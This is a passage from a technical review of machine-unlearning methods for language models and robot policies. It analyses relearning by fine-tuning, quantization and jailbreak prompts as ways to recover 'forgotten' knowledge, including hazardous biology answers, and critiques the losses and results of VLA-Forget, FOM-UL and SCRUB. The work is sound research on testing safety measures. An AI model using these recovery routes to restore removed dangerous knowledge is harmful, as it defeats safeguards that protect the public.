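Fine-tuning may make fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so the benchmark may make unlearning methods look more reliable than they would be on knowledge from pretraining. The evidence comes from a single dataset, and there are other possible explanations. For instance, random birth years might be easier to erase because they are isolated facts, but the exact years of historical events are nearly as isolated,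 and those came back.

When forgotten book titles return in a TOFU experiment, the unlearning method has failed even on what may be an easy test, but if they don't return, that is little evidence that the same method would remove something the model learned in pretraining.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by two properties. It is catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses too, and reversible if brief fine-tuning nearly restores performance on the forget set. The goal is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting.

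In the main experiments, Yi-6B, an open language model, received 100 consecutive requests to unlearn scientific paper abstracts and computer code. Its accuracy began at 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ cut these scores to 9.1% and 6.2%, and fine-tuning on the forget set then raised them to 80.0% and 65.0%. At a learning rate six times as high, both scores fell to zero, and the same fine-tuning raised them to only about 2%. Although both models performed very poorly after unlearning, only the one trained at the lower rate recovered.

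NPO showed a similar pattern but did less damage. At the lower rate, accuracy on the forget set fell to about half and recovered to 82.7%. At the higher rate, it fell to 37.8% and recovered to 57.0%.

Xu and colleagues then varied the fine-tuning data. This time, gradient ascent at 6 × 10⁻⁶ had reduced accuracy on the forget set to zero. The table shows forget-set accuracy after fine-tuning on data from different sources, with the amount of data given relative to the size of the forget set.

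| Amount of fine-tuning data | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The last column is weaker evidence of stored memories than it looks. A model that scores zero on ordinary abstracts and code has lost its general ability to predict text, along with anything it knew about those particular documents, and training on unrelated data can restore the general ability. A model retrained without the forget set would also predict much of it correctly. Without that model's score, we can't tell how much of the 65.7% depends on having seen the documents.

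Some of the recovery in these experiments must be new learning. After NPO with a KL term on the retain set, fine-tuning on the forget set raised forget-set accuracy to 83.8%, almost five points above the original model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve a model's representations, but a simpler explanation is that the model had just trained on the test examples.

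Their comparison of recovery methods is more convincing. They tried reworded prompts, a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions), five worked examples from the forget set, and rounding the weights to four bits. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, while fine-tuning raised it to 78.2%, so the forgetting would have looked almost perfect in an evaluation without fine-tuning.

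Xu and colleagues compared the models layer by layer to see what had changed inside them. Besides centered kernel alignment, they estimated Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the predictions are to each weight. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, to check whether the main direction had turned and how far the average activation had moved. The mean PCA distance averages this movement over all layers. In Yi-6B under gradient ascent, it was about 10 to 12 at the two lower learning rates, where the model recovered, and about 133 at the highest, where it didn't.

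The distance can indicate in advance whether forgetting is reversible, at least within one model and method, but it does not work as a general threshold. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B had a distance of 40.4 and recovered to 77.0% on the forget set, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a distance of 33.9 and recovered to only 0.2%. Under NPO at the highest rate, the same Llama model had a distance of just 1.3 but recovered to only 43.6%.

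Xu and colleagues came closest to irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting by combining gradient difference with WAGLE, which updates only the most influential weights. In one run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it to only 31.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because the fine-tuning used no forget-set data. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. Unlearning also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 14 points, which is a lot for forgetting they class as non-catastrophic.

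### Sentence form and topic

Hu and colleagues found that more closely related data revived more forgotten material, and BLUR, a later benchmark that ranked fine-tuning data by topic, supported a similar conclusion. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) reran the BLUR comparison and found two problems. The datasets differed in size, so one pass through each gave some models more updates than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best score, moderately relevant data often did nearly as well as highly relevant data. For Harry Potter trivia, even "lorem ipsum" filler text was about as effective.

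They proposed that sentence form matters more than topic, and tested this on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. After making the model unlearn ten authors, they asked it for each author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The question of where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, for example, includes the forgotten name. The second set contained requests for the full names of *different* authors, worded much like the test questions.

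After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the questions about the same authors restored none of the names, however long it ran, while fine-tuning on the questions about other authors restored names within a few updates. The question sets ranked in the same order under NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB, which maximises a KL divergence on the forget set, suppressed the names much earlier than gradient ascent or NPO. It was also substantially easier to reverse, and fine-tuning on the similarly worded questions restored the names completely.

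This is also a good held-out test, because the fine-tuning data that worked best contained none of the names it revived.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to the tokens that gradient ascent suppresses. Most of a typical answer is a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the fictitious author born in…", and only the last few tokens are the name. Because the phrase recurs across authors, the updates that suppress it reinforce one another. During unlearning, the loss on the stock phrases grew faster than the loss on the names. Fine-tuning on other authors restores the phrase, and the names, which unlearning had suppressed less, come back with it. The phrase acts much like the gate in the toy model.

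The proposed remedy is to have GPT-4o paraphrase the forget-set questions in many different forms before unlearning, so that no one pattern dominates. The losses on phrases and names then stayed roughly balanced, and no names came back after 50 unlearning steps. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with an average retain-set score of 0.31 against 0.16. But the fine-tuning questions in this comparison kept the original wording, which no longer matched most of what the model had unlearned. The comparison therefore leaves open how well the remedy holds up against equally varied fine-tuning data.

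The evidence for sentence form as the explanation is strongest on TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform. Yoon and colleagues also use sentence form to explain the BLUR results, but the differences in similarity are small. Their similarity score is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, and identical texts score 1. For Harry Potter, the datasets at the three levels of topical relevance score 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18. These scores are consistent with their finding that the three datasets worked about equally well, but so are many other explanations.

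### Testing the idea of a shared inhibitor

If one mechanism suppresses many facts, forcing a model to use several mechanisms should stop recovery from spreading from some facts to the rest. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction. Its hypothesis is that unlearning adds an "inhibitor", which blocks certain responses in certain contexts, and that fine-tuning on a few of the forgotten examples switches the inhibitor off for all of them.

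Layered Unlearning divides the forget set into parts and unlearns them in stages. With two parts, A and B, the first stage unlearns A while training the model to keep B, so the inhibitor learned in this stage cannot block both. The second stage unlearns A and B together. Fine-tuning on B should then remove whatever blocks B but leave the inhibitor that blocks only A.

The first test of Layered Unlearning used a classifier with 145 weights that separates clusters of points from a background. Fine-tuning on B, one part of the forgotten data, restored accuracy on A, the other part, to 93% after standard unlearning but only 30% after Layered Unlearning. Fine-tuning on A after Layered Unlearning still restored accuracy on B to 96%. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because the second stage may add an inhibitor that covers both parts, and fine-tuning on A would remove it.

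Qian and colleagues found the same one-way barrier in Zephyr-7B when they divided the forget set into three parts and unlearned with RMU. Fine-tuning on the second part brought back the third but not the first. With SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO and so closer to gradient ascent, the benefit was weaker and more even in both directions.

These results support the idea of shared inhibitors, since changing only the order of unlearning changed which facts came back. But extra unlearning could explain some of the difference, because the first part goes through unlearning at every stage and the last part only once. The method also offers little protection against someone who has examples from the first part, because fine-tuning on those recovers more of the rest.

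Layering also showed that the usual test can understate recovery. Qian and colleagues had been fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, as Deeb and Roger did. When they switched to raw text on the same subjects, recovery after ordinary RMU rose by an average of 5%. After layered RMU, it rose by 10% when they used later parts to recover earlier ones, the direction in which layering had seemed to protect best.

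## How do divergence terms on forgotten inputs work?

Relearning tests suggest that unlearning often leaves a model so close to its old state that a little training can return it there. One response is to push the model further away during unlearning, and to change its whole output distribution instead of targeting one recorded answer. VLA-Forget does this for robot policies, and FOM-UL, a closely related method, does it for language models. Both maximise a KL divergence on the forget set, but they put the two distributions in opposite orders. The order determines when the penalty takes effect and whether it ever stops.

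### The VLA-Forget objective

Ranjan and Polyzou built VLA-Forget mainly around OpenVLA, an open robot policy with seven billion parameters. An image encoder turns the camera image into features, a small network called the projector converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model predicts the action tokens. Write x for an image with its instruction and y for the recorded action. The method uses four losses, each averaged over the examples named in brackets:

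- retain loss (retain set): −ln p(y|x) + β KL(original || current)
- feature loss (retain and boundary sets): ‖h_V − h_V⁰‖² + γ‖h_P − h_P⁰‖²
- forget loss (forget set): −ln p(y|x)
- mismatch loss (forget set): KL(current || original)

Training then minimises

retain + λ_feat × feature − λ_f × forget − λ_m × mismatch

The retain loss keeps the robot's other tasks intact by training on them as usual and by holding the policy's predictions near the original ones. The feature loss compares internal representations late in the image encoder (h_V) and in the projector (h_P) with those of the original model, marked ⁰, and penalises any change. It also covers the boundary set, so for a scene where the robot should pick the red cup, the later layers should receive the same representations as before. The minus sign on the forget loss makes it plain gradient ascent.

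The mismatch loss also has a minus sign, so training increases it. Its stated purpose is to avoid shallow forgetting and "reduce recovery to the pre-unlearning behavior". For OpenVLA, the published weights are β = 0.5, λ_feat = 0.7, λ_f = 0.7 and λ_m = 0.8, so the mismatch loss (λ_m) has slightly more weight than the forget loss (λ_f).

These terms can conflict, so Ranjan and Polyzou combine their gradients with PCGrad, which finds pairs of opposing gradients and removes the conflicting component from one of them. Training has three stages, which edit the image encoder, then the projector, then the upper layers of the language model. They also cap the size of each update and end a stage early once the forget and retain scores are good enough.

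An appendix describes a "mismatch pairing" that matches each forget example with its nearest retained neighbour, so that the policy diverges on the forgotten behaviour but keeps the neighbouring one. But the formula for the mismatch loss does not include the neighbour. It compares two versions of the policy on a single forget input, so any protection for nearby behaviour has to come from the retain and feature losses.

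### The same name for different losses

*Forgetting Only What Matters*, which Ranjan and Polyzou wrote with Olivera Kotevska of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, introduces FOM-UL. Its update for each selected layer is

θ ← θ + η_F ∇forget + η_M ∇mismatch − η_R ∇retain

and all other layers stay frozen. The forget loss is again the prediction error on the forget set. The retain loss is only ordinary prediction error, without a KL term, and there is no feature loss. The mismatch loss is KL(original || current), the reverse of the order in VLA-Forget.

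It is proposed for similar reasons, and also because a broader departure from the original outputs should make the old behaviour less likely to return when someone quantizes the model.

FOM-UL divides the logits by a temperature T of at least 1 before comparing the distributions. A higher temperature flattens both distributions, which gives unlikely tokens more influence. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.50, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.06.

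As written, the mismatch loss compares predictions only for the first token after the prompt, while the forget loss sums the errors over the whole answer. If the code follows the formula, the mismatch loss mostly affects how an answer begins. Answers to TOFU questions often begin with a stock phrase, not the name that the model should forget.

*RAZOR* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026), a third method from the same group, edits image models such as CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space so that matching pairs lie close together. Its mismatch loss is a difference in similarity rather than a KL divergence. It takes the similarity of a forgotten image and its caption and subtracts their similarity in the original model. The original similarity is a constant, so the gradient of the mismatch loss is exactly the gradient of the forget loss with its sign flipped. Because *RAZOR*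 ascends one loss and descends the other, the mismatch loss in the CLIP version amounts to a larger weight on the forget loss.

The term "forward KL" is also ambiguous. Garber and Tirer (2026) point out in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* that "forward" refers to KL(model || target) in an earlier unlearning method, which is the opposite of the usual convention. In this report, the first argument of the forward KL is always the original model.

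### The two gradients

The current model assigns token i probability p_i, and the original model assigns it o_i. The original model is frozen, so only p_i depends on the current logits z_i.

For the forward KL, split the logarithm:

F = Σ_j o_j ln o_j − Σ_j o_j ln p_j

The first sum is constant. In the second, the derivative of ln p_j with respect to z_i is 1 − p_i when j = i and −p_i otherwise. The o_j add up to one, so

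∂F/∂z_i = p_i − o_i

Gradient ascent on a recorded answer uses the gradient p − e_y instead, where e_y is the one-hot target. The forward KL replaces e_y with the original model's whole prediction, so maximising it is gradient ascent with soft labels. This raises the average loss over the original model's possible answers, weighted by the probability it gave each one.

For the reverse KL,

R = Σ_j p_j ln(p_j / o_j)

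the current probabilities appear both inside and outside the logarithm. The derivative of p_j with respect to z_i is p_i(1 − p_i) when j = i and −p_i p_j otherwise. After some cancelling this gives

∂R/∂z_i = p_i [ln(p_i / o_i) − R]

A token's logit rises under ascent if its probability has grown by more than the average log ratio R, and falls otherwise. Because p_i multiplies the whole expression, the logit of a token with almost no probability left barely changes. Garber and Tirer derive both formulas for minimising a divergence, which pulls a model's predictions towards a frozen target. Ascent only reverses the sign of the update.

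Both gradients are zero when p equals o, where unlearning begins, because each divergence has its minimum of zero there. Maximising either divergence therefore has no effect until something else moves the model. After that, both terms amplify any departure from o, including one in the wrong direction. If the target's probability drifts up from 0.70 to 0.75, maximising either divergence makes the old answer even more likely. In VLA-Forget and FOM-UL, ordinary gradient ascent on the recorded answer starts the model moving in the right direction.

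By the formula, training with the mismatch loss alone should leave the model unchanged, yet *Forgetting Only What Matters* lists a variant trained this way that did forget. Something else presumably changed it first, perhaps small rounding differences between the two copies of the model.

A KL term that anchors the model on the retain set also has no gradient at the start, so it cannot counteract the first updates, as Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Unlearning That Lasts*. In their experiments, a KL-based forget loss that trained the model towards a fixed refusal had large gradients early on, while the retain gradients were small. The quality of the model's general answers fell sharply and did not recover. VLA-Forget is less exposed to this problem because its retain loss also includes ordinary prediction error, which usually has a gradient from the first step.

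### What each term adds to gradient ascent

The table uses the earlier example of four tokens with original probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, where the first is the target. The target's probability falls step by step, and the other three rise in proportion. The last three rows give the downward push that each loss exerts on the target's logit.

| Target's probability | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
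|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 2.62 | 4.22 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Push from gradient ascent | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Push from forward KL | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Push from reverse KL | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The two divergences nearly agree for small departures but differ for larger ones. The forward KL has no upper bound, because the term 0.7 ln(0.7/p) keeps growing as the target's probability p shrinks. Every further tenfold cut in p adds about 1.6 nats, and the push on the target stays close to 0.70. The forward KL therefore shares the main defect of gradient ascent, which is that it keeps rewarding suppression long after further suppression has stopped mattering.

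The reverse KL is bounded. The sum R is largest when all the probability is on the token with the lowest probability under the original model, and it then equals −ln of that original probability. In this example the maximum is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. But if the target is suppressed and the other tokens keep their old proportions, the reverse KL can never exceed −ln 0.30, about 1.2 nats, however small the target's probability becomes.

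The remaining 3.4 nats can come only from changing the other tokens' probabilities relative to one another, and at this point the reverse KL barely pushes toward that. As long as the other tokens keep their original proportions, all three losses change the logits in the same direction. When the target token's probability is 0.001, the forward KL acts like gradient ascent at 70% of its strength, and the reverse KL at less than 1%. With the weights that VLA-Forget uses, the mismatch loss would contribute about a hundredth as much as the forget loss.

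Real gradient ascent doesn't keep the proportions, because it favours the runner-up. After the five steps in the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.017, 0.899, 0.079 and 0.005. Ascent on the forward KL would then change the four logits in proportion to −0.68, +0.70, −0.01 and −0.005, and ascent on the reverse KL would change them in proportion to −0.09, +0.21, −0.11 and −0.01. Both strengthen the runner-up further and weaken everything else. If the runner-up is a paraphrase of the old answer, the penalty makes the model more certain of the paraphrase.

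The reverse KL stops increasing once the runner-up has all the probability. The gradient there is zero, and the divergence is −ln 0.20, about 1.6 nats, which is well below the maximum. Every corner where one token has all the probability is a local maximum of the reverse KL, including the one where the model is certain of the target. Which corner the model ends up in depends on where the other losses have already moved it.

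The two-action robot example from earlier did not show this limitation, because the action that was less likely under the original policy was also the correct one. The policy moved from 90% red cup to 99% blue cup, for a reverse KL of 2.22 nats out of a possible 2.30. A real policy has many action tokens, and the least likely one will rarely start a sensible movement towards the blue cup.

Things look different when the original model has memorised the answer. Suppose that it gave the target 0.99, and that the target has since fallen to 0.40 with the alternatives still in proportion. The push from gradient ascent is then 0.60, from the forward KL 0.59 and from the reverse KL 1.20. The general formula for the reverse KL on this path is

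push = p(1 − p) × (fall in the target's log-odds)

where the log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)]. A memorised target starts with high log-odds and so has a long way to fall, which makes the reverse KL strong in the middle of the process. It is still absent at the beginning and negligible at the end.

Memorised tokens are common in unlearning benchmarks. Garber and Tirer fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked words in any order, on the TOFU author profiles. Before unlearning, the fine-tuned model gave the recorded token a probability above 0.9 at 92% of the 7,211 positions they checked, and above 0.99 at 77% of them. At such positions the original model's prediction is almost the same as the one-hot target, so the forward KL does little more than increase the weight on gradient ascent.

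The forward KL adds to what the recorded answer provides mainly where the original model spread its probability over several wordings. If it gave one wording 0.5 and another 0.4, the soft labels cover both instead of only the recorded one. Even then, the penalty no longer suppresses the second wording once its probability has risen above 0.4, because p_i − o_i is then positive and ascent raises its logit.

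Garber and Tirer prove that the gradient of the reverse KL, KL(model || target), shrinks towards zero as the model approaches certainty, whatever the target, as long as the target gives every token some probability. This can hinder training, at least when the aim is to minimise the divergence. They trained LLaDA-8B to match the predictions of a frozen copy that could not see the question, using each order of the KL in turn and keeping the other settings the same. After nine epochs, the model trained with KL(model || target) still gave the recorded token a probability above 0.9 at 36% of positions, against 9% with KL(target || model). Further training did not close the gap, although both losses have the same ideal solution. In VLA-Forget, the same property would switch off the mismatch loss once the policy had become certain of a new action.

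A bounded loss is easier to run for a long time without wrecking the model. This is one reason Singh and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. By the same reasoning, the mismatch loss in VLA-Forget is safer than the one in FOM-UL. But both methods also maximise the ordinary forget loss, which is unbounded, so they still need early stopping or some other limit.

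### SCRUB, the earlier version

Kurmanji and colleagues maximised a KL divergence on the forget set three years before these methods, in SCRUB. They describe it as a student that learns selectively from a teacher. The teacher is the frozen original model, and the student starts as an exact copy. The full objective is to minimise

α × KL on the retain set + γ × prediction error on the retain set − KL on the forget set

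with KL(teacher || student), the forward KL, in both places. There is no separate gradient ascent on the recorded labels, so the divergence has to do all the forgetting.

SCRUB's first epoch starts with a student identical to its teacher, so the divergence it maximises has zero gradient at the start. Batch normalisation probably avoids this problem. This rescaling step in these networks works differently during training and testing, so a student in training mode would not quite match a teacher in test mode. The first epoch on the retain set also moves the student, because the prediction error there has a nonzero gradient.

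Optimising all the terms at once made the loss oscillate, which Kurmanji and colleagues compare to the instability of generative adversarial networks, where two networks are trained against each other. SCRUB therefore alternates between maximising and minimising epochs. The maximising stops after a fixed number of rounds, and in some settings a few extra minimising epochs repair remaining damage to performance on the retained data. SCRUB used only two maximising epochs and three minimising ones to forget an entire class of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet.

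Kurmanji and colleagues distinguish three uses for SCRUB that need different amounts of forgetting, and making forgetting durable was not its main aim. To remove a bias, they want the highest possible error on the forget set. To resolve confusion from wrong labels, they want the model to stop mixing up the affected classes. For privacy, they want the error to be only as high as in a retrained reference model, because an unusually high error can reveal that someone asked for an example to be removed.

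The divergence is most useful in the test with wrong labels. A ResNet was trained on data in which 50 images from one class and 50 from another had swapped labels, and was then made to forget those images. On test images, the original network confused the two classes 92 times on average, compared with 20 times for the network treated with SCRUB and 18 for the retrained reference. The old predictions on the forget set were wrong, and the network could learn the right ones from the correctly labelled images in the retain set. The robot needs the same kind of correction when it has to stop grasping the red cup and reach for the blue one.

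For privacy they added a "rewind". It works as follows:

1. Save a copy of the student after every epoch.
2. At the end, measure the final student's error on validation images from the same classes as the forget set. None of these images were in the training data, so this error estimates how well a network does on such images without having memorised them.
3. Go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that estimate.

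The rewind made a large difference when a ResNet had to forget 100 images from one class of CIFAR-10. An attacker tried to tell the forgotten images from ones the network had never seen, a task where guessing succeeds half the time. The attack was right 65% of the time on the original network and 78% after SCRUB, so unlearning had made the images easier to identify. Its accuracy fell to 59% after the rewind, close to the 54% for a retrained network. However, the rewind can only return to a copy of the network that already exists, so it cannot help if the error on the forget set never gets high enough.

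These experiments used small image classifiers. In the language-model test by Yoon and colleagues, SCRUB's forgetting was easy to reverse.

### Why the penalty does not single out stored knowledge

A loss on the outputs reaches the weights through the chain rule. If g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to logit i, then

∇_θ loss = Σ_i g_i ∇_θ z_i

Gradient ascent, the forward KL and the reverse KL differ only in g_i. They share the factor ∇_θ z_i, which describes how each weight affects each logit. None of the formulas has a term for where the model stores a fact, or for whether a given weight stores it or merely blocks its expression.

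In the toy model with a hundred facts and one shared gate, let s be the slope of a given loss with respect to each fact's logit, which is the same for all hundred facts. The slopes for the gate and for each strength are both proportional to s, so their ratio doesn't depend on s. Adding a mismatch loss to gradient ascent changes s, and therefore how fast the model moves, but with small steps the model follows exactly the same path. It still ends at a closed gate that a single step of fine-tuning can reopen.

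In real networks, a divergence penalty changes how strongly training pushes on different tokens and examples relative to each other, so it can change weights that gradient ascent would have left alone. Some of those weights may store part of the knowledge, in which case the penalty would make relearning harder. But that would be a side effect of the network's structure, and only a relearning test could detect it.

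Other parts of the two methods choose which weights to change. Both rank layers by how strongly the forget loss affects them compared with the retain loss, though VLA-Forget uses a related score for the image encoder and projector. The ranking does not use the mismatch loss, and a layer that only controls access to a fact could score as highly as one that stores it.

VLA-Forget's staged training may weaken the mismatch loss where it is most needed. If the image encoder learns to hide the cue for the unwanted action, the policy's outputs on forget scenes can move far from the original ones before training reaches the language model. By then the policy may be certain of some other action, and the reverse KL would do little to change the layers that turn an instruction into a movement.

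Of the four losses, only the feature loss compares internal representations directly, and it keeps them from changing. It does not apply to the forget scenes, but the boundary scenes are designed to resemble them. Keeping the boundary scenes' image features unchanged therefore probably helps preserve those of the forget scenes, including the features that the unwanted behaviour relied on.

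## What have the authors of these penalties tested?

The gradients suggest that a mismatch loss adds little once the old answer has become unlikely, but only experiments can show its effect in a real model. The VLA-Forget and FOM-UL papers both measure behaviour straight after unlearning and again after quantization, and the FOM-UL paper also tests adversarial prompts. Neither paper reports a relearning test, so neither shows whether the penalty makes forgotten behaviour harder to recover by fine-tuning.

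### VLA-Forget on robot policies

Ranjan and Polyzou tested VLA-Forget on OpenVLA-7B and on pi0-FAST, another robot policy that predicts actions token by token. Most of their data came from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of demonstrations on real robots. They also used PushT, a simulated pushing task. They added a fixed text instruction to each PushT example and put 30% of the examples in the forget set. They compared VLA-Forget with gradient ascent, NPO, SSD (which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set) and SalUn (which updates only the weights most relevant to that set).

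The table gives the results for OpenVLA-7B on Open X-Embodiment. Task success is the percentage of tasks the robot completes, and safety violations are the percentage of trials in which it does something unsafe or forbidden.

| Method | Forgetting | Task success | Safety violations | Forgetting after 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 | 68 | 17 | 72 |
| SalUn | 89 | 71 | 12 | 78 |
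| Gradient ascent | 93 | 40 | 5 | 80 |
| NPO | 90 | 74 | 8 | 82 |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 78 | 5 | 88 |

Gradient ascent and VLA-Forget both score 93 on forgetting, but the robot completes 40% of its tasks after gradient ascent and 78% after VLA-Forget. The gap is similar on PushT (22% versus 69%) and with pi0-FAST (38% versus 75%).

Most of that gap probably doesn't come from the mismatch loss. The gradient-ascent baseline maximises the forget loss and does nothing to protect other tasks, while VLA-Forget has a retain loss, a feature loss and a restricted set of trainable layers. NPO is a stronger baseline, and VLA-Forget beats it by three points on forgetting and four on task success, though scores typically varied by one to three points between random seeds. The tables omit the original policy's task success, so they don't show how much VLA-Forget reduced it. On the retain set, VLA-Forget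 lowered action-token accuracy by 21 percentage points, compared with 45 for gradient ascent.

The paper reports its main results as averages over five seeds. But its appendix lists a single seed, 42, and contains what looks like a leftover note that the final paper should report five.

### VLA-Forget without the mismatch loss

In the main ablation, each run leaves out part of the policy or the retain terms, but none leaves out the mismatch loss. A longer table in the appendix includes runs without that loss and runs with different weights on it.

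| Mismatch weight | Forgetting | Drop in accuracy on forget set | Retained performance | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 0.84 | 88 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 0.87 | 91 | 78 |
| 0.8 (published setting) | 93 | 0.88 | 91 | 78 |
| 1.0 | 93 | 0.88 | 91 | 78 |
| 1.5 | 94 | 0.89 | 89 | 76 |

Removing the term made every score slightly worse. Most differences are no larger than the usual variation between seeds, though the change in forget-set accuracy is slightly larger. Forgetting also rises fairly steadily with the term's weight, so a small real effect is plausible and would fit the mathematics of the reverse KL.

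It is harder to explain why retained performance fell when the term was removed, since the term acts only on the forget set. Early stopping might be the reason, because a policy that forgets faster may take fewer steps that damage other tasks. Ranjan and Polyzou did not test this.

They also did not quantize or fine-tune the policy trained without the mismatch loss. The table therefore shows how the mismatch loss affects forgetting immediately after unlearning, but they say they included it to prevent later recovery.

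### FOM-UL on language models

*Forgetting Only What Matters* tests FOM-UL on three benchmarks: TOFU, KnowUnDo (private and copyrighted material) and MUSE (BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books). The detailed forgetting scores come from GPT-2 and two models with a billion parameters each. The largest model, Llama-2-7B, appears only in a table of resource use.

The memorization and utility scores measure, from 0 to 10, how closely the model's text overlaps with a reference answer. Memorization is measured on the forget set, so lower is better, and utility on the retain set, so higher is better. A privacy score compares how well an attacker can identify forgotten examples in the unlearned model and in a retrained reference model, and zero is ideal.

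On TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, FOM-UL reduced memorization from 5.80 to 1.24 and left utility unchanged at 2.90. LUNAR, which redirects the model's internal activations, came closest on memorization at 1.28, but it lowered utility to 2.06.

The results on the other benchmarks are much less reliable. For the untouched model and each of the seven methods, the four average scores on the news articles are identical to those on the Harry Potter books. The untouched Llama model also has the same four scores on TOFU, KnowUnDo and both parts of MUSE. Different texts should not give identical results to two decimal places, so at least some of these numbers are probably copying errors. I would not count these results as evidence that FOM-UL works across datasets.

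### The FOM-UL ablation

The FOM-UL ablation trains the model with one loss at a time. The scores for memorizing exact wording and for memorizing facts are identical in every row, so the table shows them once.

| Training | Memorization | Privacy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 5.80 | 8.80 | 2.90 |
| Forget loss only | 1.56 | 8.31 | 2.83 |
| Retain loss only | 2.28 | 7.30 | 4.62 |
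| Mismatch loss only | 1.56 | −6.44 | 4.66 |
| All three losses | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.90 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the mismatch loss alone suppresses memorized text as well as gradient ascent does. Its privacy score has the opposite sign from gradient ascent's, which the paper attributes to over-unlearning. The full method's score is closest to zero, perhaps because its losses push the score in opposite directions.

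But the utility scores undermine the comparison. Training on the retain set could plausibly raise utility above that of the untouched model, because the set contains related answers. The formula for the mismatch loss uses only forget prompts, so the loss has no obvious way to improve retained answers by 61%. However, the paper's pseudocode also passes retain data to the mismatch loss, so the "mismatch only" run may have trained on both sets. Alternatively, the two high scores may come from a different scale or evaluation.

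Either way, the utility column can't show which loss does less damage. Without that comparison, low memorization is weak evidence of successful unlearning, because a broken model also fails to reproduce text. Another problem is that the retain-only run, which has no loss targeting the forget set, achieves about three quarters of the full method's reduction in memorization.

The ablation also lacks the most useful comparison, the forget and retain losses together without the mismatch loss. A variant in the main results, "FOM-UL + GA", may be close to this, but the paper does not define it clearly enough to tell. It scores 2.96 on memorization, so if it differs from the full method only in lacking the mismatch loss, that loss makes a large difference. The paper's sensitivity analysis changes which layers the method updates, and how many, but keeps the losses fixed. In that analysis, memorization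 is 1.42 after updating four middle and late layers and 4.80 after updating four early ones, so the choice of layers matters a great deal.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small number of allowed values. In the simple scheme that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe, the gap between allowed values is

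Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. With four bits the gap is 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. If unlearning has lowered that weight to 0.21, it also becomes 0.2, and the edit disappears. With eight bits the gap is only 0.00625. The two weights become about 0.231 and 0.213, and most of the edit survives.

Whether an edit survives rounding depends on the weight's starting position as well as the edit's size. A change from 0.251 to 0.249 moves the rounded weight from 0.3 to 0.2, while a change from 0.16 to 0.24 leaves it at 0.2. These cases contradict the claim in *Forgetting Only What Matters* that edits smaller than half a gap always vanish and larger ones always survive. Only an edit of at least a full gap is certain to survive. If weights lie evenly between the rounding boundaries, an edit of a fiftieth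 of a gap changes about one rounded weight in fifty.

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE, with and without terms to protect retained knowledge. With those terms, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. The average rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization. 8-bit quantization changed little. Two more advanced 4-bit schemes, GPTQ and AWQ, gave similar results to simple rounding.

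In one run on the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent with a KL term on the retain set cut the score for verbatim recall from 99.8 to 13.0. Quantization then largely returned the model to its earlier state. Verbatim recall rose to 75.6, compared with 85.3 for the original model after the same quantization. The score on retained knowledge rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the quantized original's 50.5.

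Gradient ascent without a retain term scored zero on retained knowledge, so there was no working model left to restore. It also recalled none of the unlearned material before or after quantization, which made it appear perfectly resistant.

Later results show less recovery in some settings. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that typical unlearning edits were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between 4-bit values. Gradient ascent lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology questions from 76.3% to 26.0%, about the level of guessing, and quantization raised it only to 31.0%. After NPO, quantization lowered accuracy slightly, from 44.3% to 42.3%. Tiny edits therefore make recovery possible but do not determine how much behaviour returns.

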